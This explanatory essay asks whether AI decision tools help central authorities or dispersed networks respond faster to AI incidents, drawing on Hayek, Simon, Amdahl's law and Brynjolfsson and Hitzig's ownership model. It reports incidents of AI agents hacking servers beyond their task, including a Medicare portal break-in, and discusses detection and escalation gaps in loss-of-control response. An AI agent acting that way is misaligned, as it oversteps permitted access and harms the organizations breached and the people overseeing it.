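# Whether AI decision tools speed up central authorities more than pluralist networks

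## What it means for an authority or a network to respond quickly

AI decision tools are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that read reports, monitor events and draft documents for people who have to make decisions. Governments, companies, law firms, newspapers and research groups all use them, so it is not obvious whom they help most. One view is that they remove the delays that have slowed centralized governments and agencies. Another is that they help many independent actors notice problems sooner and coordinate by choosing actions that fit together. A third is that rules, incentives and politics determine how fast everyone responds, and better information changes little. The disagreement bears on whether one body should control very advanced AI on the ground that only a single body could react in time.

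In a hypothetical case, a company's research division runs an AI agent that starts breaking into other organizations' servers to collect data for its task. If a national AI agency is responsible for responding, an inspector sees a sign of the break-ins and reports it up the chain to the agency's director, who orders the company to suspend the system. If no such agency exists, different people can respond without each other's permission. An outside auditor notices strange traffic and warns the targets, engineers at a rival firm recognize the pattern and block it, a journalist publishes the story, and one of the victims asks a court for an injunction.

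The agency is a *central authority*, meaning a body, such as a government, an agency or a single national AI project, whose decisions pass through one top decision-maker or chain of command. The auditor, the rival, the journalist and the court belong to a *pluralist network*, meaning many independent actors with no common superior, each able to notice a problem and act on it. For both, *response time* runs from the first sign of a problem to an action that affects it. It includes any time before someone notices the sign. An order to suspend the wrong system does not end the response time, so accuracy matters as well as speed. Who could physically switch a system off is a separate question.

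The *centralization case* is the argument that one authority should control advanced AI because dispersed checks would respond too slowly. It relies on the possibility of a *fast takeoff*, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months instead of years. In that time, lawsuits, newspaper investigations and negotiations among rivals might all end too late, while an authority with one chain of command could give an order at once. AI tools strengthen the argument if they remove central authorities' own delays, but weaken it if they speed up networks at least as much.

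Writers disagree about how quickly an AI takeoff must happen to count as fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* is the subject of the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. The reference entry *AI takeoff* uses "hard takeoff" for anything from minutes to months. Comparing institutions is most useful for takeoffs that last weeks or months, because no agency or court would finish reading the first report within minutes, and both would probably have more than enough time over decades.

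No real country is purely one form or the other. A democracy has central agencies run by a single director, and an autocracy has local offices whose staff notice problems first and settle some of them without consulting superiors. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat centralization among international institutions as a spectrum, with trade highly centralized under the World Trade Organization and environmental agreements much less so. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, distinguish where information is held from where someone works out what to do with it, a distinction the word "centralized" tends to blur. Information is almost always spread through the population, which is the starting point of the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about *local knowledge*, meaning what people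 on the spot know and cannot easily write down or send to a distant decision-maker. It can be processed in one place, as when an election commission counts votes, or in many, as when traders arrive at a price. Armies and bureaucracies lie in between, because their lower levels send reports up and receive orders but handle routine matters themselves.

China combines elements of a central authority and a network. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". The phrase suggests that even a highly centralized state expects to need many people watching for threats. The comparison is therefore between more and less centralized arrangements, and often between two parts of the same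 arrangement.

### The stages of a response

A response passes through roughly six stages. A person or a program notices a sign of a problem (detection), and the news reaches someone who can deal with it (reporting). Staff work out what happened and how bad it is (analysis), then write the order, the court filing or the article (drafting). Someone authorized to do so checks and approves the text (review and approval). Finally, people carry out the decision (implementation).

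In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the response more coarsely, into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in all three. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking. There is no clear threshold for escalating an incident to an emergency response, so officials would have to decide during the incident whether it was an emergency.

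Some stages of a response can take much longer than others. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. After the weekend, on 14 September, they began to validate the report, with repairs already under way, and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after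 the email.

The period from the break-in to 14 September lasted 87 days, and the agency had no message to read for the first 83. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it should have handled its response better.

A dispersed actor took about as long over a similar incident. On 17 June AI agents tried a crude and unsuccessful hack on a US Department of Education website. Cable, Chiu and colleagues disclosed it to the department on 25 September, 100 days later, according to their *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). They were working with the research lab Transluce, which had found the attempt through its own investigation, according to Huamani and Burke (2026) in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Two incidents are too few to show which form is faster, particularly as the Australian agency depended on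 a private company for its first warning. But in both, most of the time passed before the affected agency knew there was anything to analyse. The Future Society's report (2026) on a 2025 roundtable in Athens includes among its headings the findings that incidents are detected too late and that response capacity exists only on paper.

The stages of a response also do not always come in order. In July 2026, iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that an OpenAI agent had spent days hacking a company and that OpenAI did not notice for a week, well after the threat had been contained. If a response ends when the danger does, this one was over before OpenAI's own response had started.

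Current AI tools help with some stages much more than others. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for decisions in organizations, describes tools that sort incoming cases so that managers look first at what matters, summarize long material, and let a manager test a plan against objections and alternative scenarios. Sorting helps with detection and reporting, summaries and tests help with analysis, and language models are an obvious fit for drafting. A sorting tool on the Services Australia inbox might have saved most of the 36 hours, though none of the 83 days before the email arrived. Automated reading is also better suited than human reading to sifting billions of agent runs, so a developer could use it to shorten detection too.

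A summary may help a director read faster, but much of the time in review and approval can consist of waiting for a meeting, a consultation or a legal opinion, and somebody still has to take responsibility for the order. Implementation depends on people and machines outside the office. *Behavioural feasible set* also cites an older finding, from research on how organizations direct attention, that decisions often fail at noticing and escalation and less often at analysis. If so, analysis, where language models are most obviously useful, may not be the stage that most needs help.

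### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that the national agency in the opening case needs 150 days from first sign to effective action. All the figures below are invented.

| Stage | Days without AI tools | Analysis and drafting ten times faster | Analysis and drafting instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Analysis | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Drafting | 20 | 2 | 0 |
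| Review and approval | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Implementation | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **150** | **114** | **110** |

Making two of the six stages ten times faster shortens the whole process by about a quarter. Making them instantaneous would save only four more days, because the other four stages still take 110 days. Those stages are the *bottleneck*, the part of a process that limits its total speed.

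The general rule comes from computing, where it goes by the name of Amdahl's law. Call the original total time 1, and let p be the share of it that a tool makes s times faster. That share now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is 40/150, or about 0.27, and s is 10, which gives a factor of about 1.32. As s grows without limit, the factor approaches 1/(1 − p), or about 1.36 in this case, and no tool for analysis and drafting can raise it above that. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same ceiling to AI-assisted work in general. AI agents take over the routine subtasks, but the novel part still requires human thought, and adding agents does not speed it up.

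Tools affect several stages by different amounts, and *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives a more flexible version that accounts for this. In this version, each stage's share of the original time is divided by that stage's own speed-up, and the reciprocal of the sum is the overall speed-up. If the agency's tools also halved the time for detection and reporting, the total would fall from 114 days to 104.

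The same arithmetic applies to improvements that involve no AI. Cutting approval from 60 days to 20 would save 40 days, as much as making analysis and drafting instant. Another way to save time is to do the approval early. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements for AI crises, so that decision-makers do not have to negotiate from scratch when one occurs.

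How much the tool shortens the total time depends on p. If approval had taken 10 days instead of 60, the original total would have been 100 days, p would have been 0.4, and the tenfold tool would have cut the total to 64 days. Much of the dispute over AI and central authority is in effect about how large p is in real institutions, and whether it is larger in agencies than in networks.

The formula assumes that the stages happen in sequence and that the amount of work stays fixed. An agency might instead use its tools to handle more cases without finishing any of them sooner, a possibility that *The Novelty Bottleneck* also raises. The assumption about sequence fits networks less well, because their members work in parallel. If one actor can fix the problem alone, the network responds as fast as its quickest capable member. If five firms must all block the same agent, the response takes as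 long as the slowest firm needs, plus the time spent coordinating. A tool that speeds up one good auditor could therefore greatly shorten the response time in the first situation and leave it unchanged in the second.

### Relative gain, resulting rank and sufficiency

"Does AI favor central authorities?" can mean at least three things: which side's response speeds up more (*relative gain*), which side is faster once both have the tools (*resulting rank*), or whether either side is fast enough for the problem at hand (*sufficiency*). People arguing about the subject often shift from one question to another, even though the answers can differ.

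In an invented example, the network in the opening case takes 100 days to respond: 5 for detection, 5 for reporting, 10 for analysis, 10 for drafting, 30 for approval by editors and judges, and 40 for the measures to take effect. If analysis and drafting become ten times faster, the total falls to 82 days. The agency gains more, both as a ratio (1.32 against 1.22) and in days (36 against 18), but the network is still faster. If the network had started at 120 days and saved only five, the agency would have overtaken it, at 114 days against 115. Relative gain is also ambiguous, since a network that went from 30 days to 15 would gain more than the agency as a ratio but less in days.

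Whether a response is fast enough depends on a deadline that neither the agency nor the network sets. If the damage becomes irreversible after 120 days, the tools make the agency fast enough when it would otherwise have been too slow, and the network was fast enough already. If the deadline is 60 days, both are too slow, and it hardly matters which misses it by less. Creating a responder also takes time. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A response time measured from the first sign of trouble excludes this setup time, but anyone proposing a new central authority has to count it.

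The deadline for a response might be only a few months away. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after a developer deploys AI that can fully automate AI research. They estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years' worth would. For a span of four months or less, the probabilities fall to about 40% for three years of progress and 10% for ten. Three years separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, and a jump in capability does not necessarily bring a disaster with a fixed deadline. Still, four months is about how long the invented agency needs with its new tools (114 days, 60 of them spent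 waiting for approval).

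## The view that AI gives the advantage to central authorities

People who expect AI to favor central authorities usually start from two old explanations of why such authorities do badly. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the people at the top lack the knowledge they need, because it is scattered among millions of others. Ten years later, Herbert Simon argued that people can think through only so much, which implies that those at the top could not process all that knowledge even if they had it. If AI eases both limits, central authorities might gain the most from it, because they suffered the most from them.

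### Scattered knowledge and limited minds

In the dispute about socialism that Hayek joined, Ludwig von Mises had argued that a state owning all the factories and machines would have no market prices for them, and so could not compare production plans. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error as surpluses and shortages appeared. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which compares forms of planning by simulation, notes that the debate already had the structure of an algorithm. A faster computer could run Lange's procedure better.

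Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has all the information relevant to planning an economy. He conceded that a planner who did would face only a problem of logic. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as an idle machine, a worker whose skills would be better used elsewhere, or a steamer about to sail half empty. Shippers and estate agents make their living from such facts, which may soon stop being true. Statistics cannot convey these facts to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. The planner therefore has to leave many decisions to what Hayek calls the "man on the spot".

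Hayek's argument against central planning is partly about speed. He thought the economic problem was mainly one of adapting rapidly to change, and he rejected sending all the knowledge to a central board that would combine it and issue orders. He argued that decisions had to be made locally so that people would use local knowledge promptly. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) gives the same reading of Hayek, listing reaction time as well as collecting knowledge among the problems of centralization. Someone on the spot can act without reporting to anyone first, and often without waiting for approval.

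Local actors still need to know something about the rest of the world, and in Hayek's account they learn it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and its users use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce. When an AI agent starts breaking into servers, there is no similar price increase to alert the next victim. Hayek's case against central boards therefore applies more easily to AI incidents than his explanation of how everyone else coordinates.

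In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected to the economists' picture of a decision-maker who knows every option, values every outcome and computes the best choice. He saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. He estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he could cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100. Someone selling a house may similarly set an acceptable price and take the first offer above it. A minister who received every report in the country would likewise have to ignore most of them.

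Chess also illustrates the difference between the two limits. Computers overcame Simon's limit in chess long ago, but chess has no local knowledge, since both players can see the whole board. A government can face one limit without the other. It may record everything but read little of it, or have enormous computing power but no reports worth analysing.

Brynjolfsson and Benzell argued in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2018) that leaders of large companies and states had to consult other people and delegate decisions because knowledge was scattered and one person could absorb only so much of it. Those limits made organizations inefficient, but they also kept leaders' power in check.

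### The claim that AI removes both limits

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known version of the claim. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Dictatorships concentrate information and power, which was inefficient in the twentieth century because nobody could process all the information fast enough. He gives this as one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it learns better from more data, so concentrating information and power may become a decisive advantage.

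Harari's main example is a government that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical data with a central authority. He argues that this government would gain a great advantage in genetics over societies that keep such data private. That is plausible, but genomes barely change from year to year, and researchers can spend years studying them. An official responding to an emergency needs to know what happened that morning. A large central database helps with that only if the morning's events reach it quickly, and Harari's essay gives little reason to think they would.

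In a later interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari is more tentative. He calls the advantage to centralized systems "one prominent hypothesis", says that nobody knows yet whether it is correct, and expresses doubts about dictators who rely on AI.

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, makes a related prediction in a 2025 column. Two decades earlier, he had described a "J-curve" in which mature democracies and consolidated autocracies were both stable, while countries between them in openness were fragile. He now thinks AI could reverse the curve and make closed systems the most stable, because whoever controls the largest datasets can watch people and shape what they see and believe. He makes an exception if decentralized open-source models prevail, and mentions Taiwanese engineers and activists who are working toward that. But Bremmer is predicting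 which governments will survive, and a secure government can still take months to act on a warning.

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu rejected "AI socialism", the idea that planners could use AI to work out the best allocation of resources, as a superficial critique of Hayek. He doubts that an AI could do all the data collection and computation that markets do, and argues that even if it could, the concentration of power would be a serious worry. He also reads Hayek as caring about the creation of information as much as its use. A planner's AI can learn from what people have already done, but it has no data on what a shopkeeper would have discovered by trying something new.

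*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a related worry, that AI advice can become so accurate that people stop making the effort that produces general knowledge. In the worst case, that knowledge eventually vanishes, even though everyone still receives good personal advice. The paper also gives some support to pooling knowledge, because better sharing of human-generated knowledge always raises welfare in the model. A central authority could therefore gain from collecting what people know and later lose if they stop learning.

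Acemoglu takes the challenge to Hayek from companies more seriously. When he wrote, Google and Microsoft were leading AI development, and both were in the business of centralizing information. If he is right, AI may concentrate knowledge without giving it to governments. A ministry could come to depend more on a few firms for information it lacks.

### A model of headquarters and local managers

Harari and Bremmer explain why AI might favor the center but don't specify when it would. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives conditions, using a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each café can belong either to headquarters or to its manager. The three parties first agree on who owns each café. Each party then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally,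 the cafés earn money and the parties divide it.

The division depends on what each party could achieve without the others. Suppose headquarters and the two managers arrive in a random order, and each receives the average of what its arrival adds (the Shapley value). The managers cannot form a partnership without headquarters, so a manager counts as working alone in the half of the orders where headquarters arrives later. In a sixth of the orders, the manager joins headquarters only, and in the remaining third, the manager joins both headquarters and the other manager. The manager's reward for extra effort is the average of what that effort would add in these three situations, weighted 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

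Two numbers describe the business. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing, and if λ is 2, it doubles the effort's value. *Local autonomy*, α, is the share, from 0 to 1, of the effort's value that a manager could realize without headquarters.

Let v be what a manager's effort adds when working with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to fall back on but benefits from coordination, and the part of the reward that depends on ownership is λv/6. If the managers own the cafés, it is v/6 + αv/2. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or, multiplying by six, when

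λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. Everyone in the model invests too little, because each receives only part of the benefit, so stronger incentives increase the total surplus. Central ownership therefore produces a larger surplus whenever the condition holds. With α at 0.3, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.9, which means coordination has to nearly double the value of local effort. Central ownership can still produce a larger surplus when λ is lower if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough.

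The model has so far assumed that any owner could run a café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next add Hayek's local knowledge as a separate asset, without which a café is worthless. If managers cannot transfer that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning the buildings. Its incentives stay the same, while the managers lose their fallback and invest less. Local ownership is then better however large λ is, because headquarters cannot coordinate cafés that it does not know how to run.

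AI changes this result through *codification*, which turns local knowledge into data or model weights that people can copy and move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens. AI makes written records easier to search, learns skills from recordings of experts who could not have explained them, and finds patterns that no human knew, for example in fraud. Once the knowledge can move with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Local ownership is then no longer guaranteed to win, but central ownership still has to meet the condition. Headquarters' knowledge may also become easier to pass on to the managers, a possibility that Avi Goldfarb develops in his reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*.

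People with local knowledge may have good reason to keep it to themselves. In a 2018 example by Brynjolfsson and Benzell, a wholesaler uses AI to learn everything a shopkeeper knows about local demand. The total surplus rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4 in the example's units, but the shopkeeper's portion falls from 3/32 to zero. A regional official whose influence depends on knowing the region would face a similar choice about what to put into the ministry's database.

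### How much the center can process

The last step in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model adds Simon's limit. There are now N managers, and headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them. Assets that headquarters owns but cannot process get the worst of both arrangements, since nobody coordinates them and their managers have no fallback. If the managers are all alike, central ownership wins when

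λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two managers and K = 2, this reduces to the earlier condition. Like that one, it is sufficient but not necessary. The table gives the threshold for ten managers with α = 0.3.

| Managers that headquarters can process (K) | N/K | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 |

A headquarters that can follow only two of its ten cafés needs coordination to make effort almost seven times as valuable. One that can follow all ten needs coordination to make effort only about 40% more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is quickly raising this capacity (K). Models can read hundreds of pages or more at once, look up relevant facts in very large collections, and produce each answer faster and more cheaply than before.

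This is the most persuasive part of the case for central authorities, but it depends on AI changing K more than it changes the other numbers. AI could also multiply the things that need watching, as it would if every firm ran thousands of agents. If N doubles from 10 to 20 while K doubles from 5 to 10, the threshold stays at 2.7. Managers could also use AI themselves, which could raise α. If headquarters can process all ten cafés but α rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the threshold goes back up from 1.4 to 2.0.

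K may also have a ceiling. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models managers whose AI tools take over routine coordination while some consequential decisions still need a person. However good the tools become, those decisions take up a fraction f of a manager's capacity for each subordinate, so a manager can supervise at most 1/f subordinates, or 20 if f is 5%. The model's values for f are assumed, not measured, but the reasoning is the same as in the bottleneck formula.

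### Evidence from firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support for their predictions mostly in retail. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields built a computer system that told each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. A store manager's job, according to the co-founder Debbi Fields, was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and could see sales of each product in real time. Its central managers, rather than its store managers, decided what each store stocked and how much of it.

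In these cases, decisions moved from local managers to headquarters, and at Mrs. Fields the central instructions changed with the day's customer traffic. That answers Hayek's objection for one kind of decision. But decisions about baking cookies are among the easiest local decisions to codify. The same few choices come up every day in every store, and the company can soon tell from sales figures whether they were right. A government agency dealing with a new kind of AI incident has few earlier cases to learn from and may not find out for months whether its order worked.

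Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. They also cite research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. This evidence is weaker because market share measures the size of firms, not where decisions happen inside them, and a large chain can give its store managers a great deal of freedom.

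Most of these changes also came before modern AI, and earlier technologies differed in whether they favored central control. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) found that among American and European manufacturers, planning software for plant managers and design software for production workers were associated with more local autonomy, while data networks were associated with less. One explanation is that better information lets people solve more problems themselves, while better communication makes it easier to refer problems to a superior. An AI system can do both, by helping a plant manager diagnose a fault or by sending a summary of the fault to headquarters. We can't tell from these results which use will dominate.

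Newer evidence about AI itself is just as hard to interpret. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* cites a study of more than 3,100 firms in which public companies reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. With fewer layers, a report passes through fewer people before it reaches the top. But a company might remove middle managers either because the chief executive can now direct everyone or because employees no longer need direction.

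The conference slides for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* contain an example of this ambiguity. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson list AI-native start-ups among the organizations that are becoming more centralized, and quote a co-founder of one, Gamma. A manager there needed better analytics and built a system that anyone could use instead of asking a data team. That sounds more like decentralization, since the manager didn't have to rely on a central team.

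### Exceptions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not think that every decision will move to the center. In the abstract of their September 2025 draft, they wrote that powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control, but in a later version they wrote, slightly more cautiously, that it "can shift" it. The exceptions they discuss matter a good deal for emergencies.

Communication delays mean that some decisions have to be made locally. A rover on Mars has to act for itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive, and a drone in combat or a trading program may need to react within milliseconds. Such delays are trivial for decisions that take weeks. They matter more if an AI agent can do its damage in seconds, because the program that blocks it then has to run on the victim's own network. Headquarters can still write that program's rules in advance, so it doesn't necessarily lose authority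 when the program acts locally.

Rare cases are a more serious difficulty. AI systems learn common patterns well but can fail where they have seen few examples, and people often generalize better from a handful of cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink. They add in their slides that the objection "fights the premise" of the workshop, which was about AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. The reply is fair on that premise, but an agency choosing software this year has to ask how well it handles unfamiliar situations, such as the first serious incident of its kind.

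The law can also keep decisions dispersed when central control would be cheaper. Competition rules stop mergers, privacy rules stop companies and agencies from pooling data, and licensing rules require a human pilot or physician. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence. A government can change many of these rules, but that takes time, and a rule that protects the public in normal conditions may be hard to suspend safely in a crisis.

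Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of upheaval, innovation or uncertainty, when rapid reactions to local information are especially valuable. This exception bears most directly on a fast takeoff, and evidence from the Great Recession supports it. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) compared firms that had given their plant managers more power before the recession with firms that had kept power at headquarters. The decentralized firms did better in the sectors that the crisis hit hardest. In a 2017 working paper, the same researchers attributed the result to the greater value of local information and urgent action in turbulent times.

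The result fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. When conditions change every week, nobody has had time to codify the newest local knowledge, so managers cannot yet transfer it, and local ownership does better whatever the value of λ. A fast takeoff would be about as turbulent as anything a government has faced. The period for which people most want a central authority could therefore be when its information is most out of date.

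The study by Aghion and colleagues is good evidence against assuming that a crisis always calls for a single commander, but much weaker evidence about a crisis in which one uncooperative firm can undo everyone else's work. Plant managers in a recession can usually make different choices without harming one another, since one factory can cut prices while another changes its product. If a dangerous AI system could move to whichever company failed to block it, the companies would have to coordinate their actions, and λ would be very high. Aghion and colleagues measured how firms performed, not how well they coordinated in an emergency, and they add that decentralization is the wrong choice in many environments.

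### From firms to governments

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model favors central ownership when it produces more economic surplus, and does not measure response time. Its stages happen in order but have no set duration. The closest thing to speed is K, which they describe as how much headquarters can take in during a decision cycle. If an agency has ten cases waiting and can process two a day, the last case waits until the fifth day. If K rises from two to ten, the agency can process all of them on the first day. This speeds up analysis but does not shorten a 60-day approval process, so a rise in K could make central ownership much more productive and still leave the agency slow.

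A company can get a café's sales records by buying the café, but a government usually cannot buy what auditors, journalists and AI developers know in this way and has to rely on legal powers or their cooperation. OpenAI documented its agent's break-in to the Australian Medicare portal at least 29 days before it emailed the responsible agency. The knowledge was already in writing, so codification would not have brought it to the agency sooner, and neither would a larger K.

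Walmart also has rivals. If its headquarters stocks the wrong goods, customers go elsewhere, and managers can see from competitors' sales that something is wrong. Even after decades of concentration, the four largest retailers hold less than half the market. By the definitions used here, a highly centralized company is still one member of a pluralist network. The success of such companies is some reason to expect that AI will help individual organizations centralize, but much less reason to expect that a single national authority, with no competitor to expose its mistakes, would do equally well.

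A simulation could compare the two arrangements directly, but it would have to include discovery, which Hayek thought was the hardest part of the problem. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* simulates different planning procedures but does not yet give planners and firms a common task of discovering something new. A stronger test would have planners and firms search among changing technologies, make irreversible investments, and learn from failures.

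Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also leaves out political motives. The parties choose the ownership arrangement together, and none of them would prefer a smaller surplus with more personal power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss politics separately, warning that economic concentration can bring lobbying power and control over public information, and they think much depends on whether the powerful remain accountable. Governments have sometimes had the information they needed and used it to do harm. Acemoglu's Project Syndicate column gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information to know what he was doing, and used it to extract as much grain as possible. A better planning system would not have prevented the famine, and might have helped officials collect the grain faster.

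## The view that AI gives the advantage to dispersed actors

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI moves knowledge from local managers to headquarters. Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that AI can also move knowledge in the other direction. Staff at a franchise chain's headquarters know a great deal about marketing and suppliers that they have never written down, while the franchise manual already covers many of the decisions a local branch makes. If AI can capture that unwritten knowledge, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers without belonging to a chain. In the model's terms, local autonomy (α) would rise, and coordination would have to be worth more for central ownership to be the better arrangement.

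A specialist agency is in much the same position as the franchise headquarters. A technician who finds an unfamiliar program on a hospital's servers may have to report it to a national cyber agency and wait for the experts there to identify it. With an AI system that has the experts' skills, the technician could identify the program and disconnect the affected machines the same day. The hospital would save time on analysis and could report to the agency afterwards.

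Goldfarb also expects individuals to gain abilities that used to require a department. He cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation challenge. That is good evidence that AI can stand in for colleagues. But central agencies can buy the same tools, and the experiment does not show how an individual with AI would compare with a department that also has it.

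How widely the tools spread also matters. Goldfarb notes that by 2000 more than 90% of large US establishments used the internet for basic services, and that by late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. He thinks powerful AI could spread as quickly if several developers keep competing and regulators permit *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. But these figures don't distinguish users of the best models from users of older or weaker ones. In a fast takeoff, how long outsiders wait for the best models could matter more than how many people use AI.

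Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat such companies as a sign of centralization, but Goldfarb replies that they could equally be a radical form of decentralization. A thousand such companies would form a pluralist network, however much power each founder had within their own company.

Goldfarb warns that decentralization could leave people with fragmented information and more polarized views, and could make cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and advanced weapons available to more people. Both dangers affect response time, because actors who disagree about what is happening will take longer to coordinate, and a network with twice as many capable defenders may also face twice as many attackers.

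### Information tools and communication tools

In their 2014 study of manufacturers, Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen found that information tools were associated with more local autonomy and communication tools with less. Goldfarb and his opponents can both cite this finding in support of their views. AI makes it easier both to solve a problem on the spot and to pass it to a superior, so the question is which of these it helps with more.

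Suppose a regional inspector would need six days to work out what an unfamiliar AI system is doing. Referring the case to headquarters would take five: one day for the inspector to write a report, three days in a queue, and one day of analysis. The inspector therefore refers it. If both offices then get an AI tool that makes writing and analysis ten times faster, the inspector needs 0.6 days alone, while a referral still takes 3.2 days, almost all of it in the queue. The inspector now decides the case locally, even though headquarters has the same tool.

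The result reverses if headquarters lets its AI system answer referrals without human review. The queue disappears, a referral takes 0.2 days, and the inspector has a reason to refer every case. AI is therefore likely to resemble the information tools in the 2014 study while people at the top review each case, and the communication tools once they stop. A rule that requires headquarters to approve every decision would also remove the inspector's advantage.

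Newer evidence is hard to classify for the same reason. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which generative AI raised workers' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, partly by spreading best practices. Knowledge reached people who lacked it, as Goldfarb would predict. Yet Klein and Wieczorek use the result to support the idea that AI could let large hierarchical firms grow, because a company can use such a tool to keep control of more staff. A plant manager or novice with more freedom still has a boss, so findings from inside firms are only indirect evidence about independent courts, auditors and rivals.

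### How AI agents could make agreements cheaper

Independent actors often fail to act together because reaching an agreement takes more effort than it is worth. Economists call this burden *transaction costs*, which include finding the people affected by a decision, negotiating terms with them and enforcing the result. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if transaction costs were low enough, a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute privately, without a regulator. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could make such bargains common. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The idea also has support from a public funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a programme thesis for the agency, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs.

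One of Krier's examples is a negotiation over whether a delivery truck can drive down a residential street. Each resident has a personal agent that has learned their preferences from conversations. The parents of a child with asthma particularly want to avoid diesel fumes, so their agent announces a high price for entering the street. The truck's agent adds up the residents' prices and compares the total with the cost of another route. If the truck's agent pays for entry, an automated escrow account can hold the money until the agents have checked that everyone kept to the terms. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, the agents can drop their prices and clear the road.

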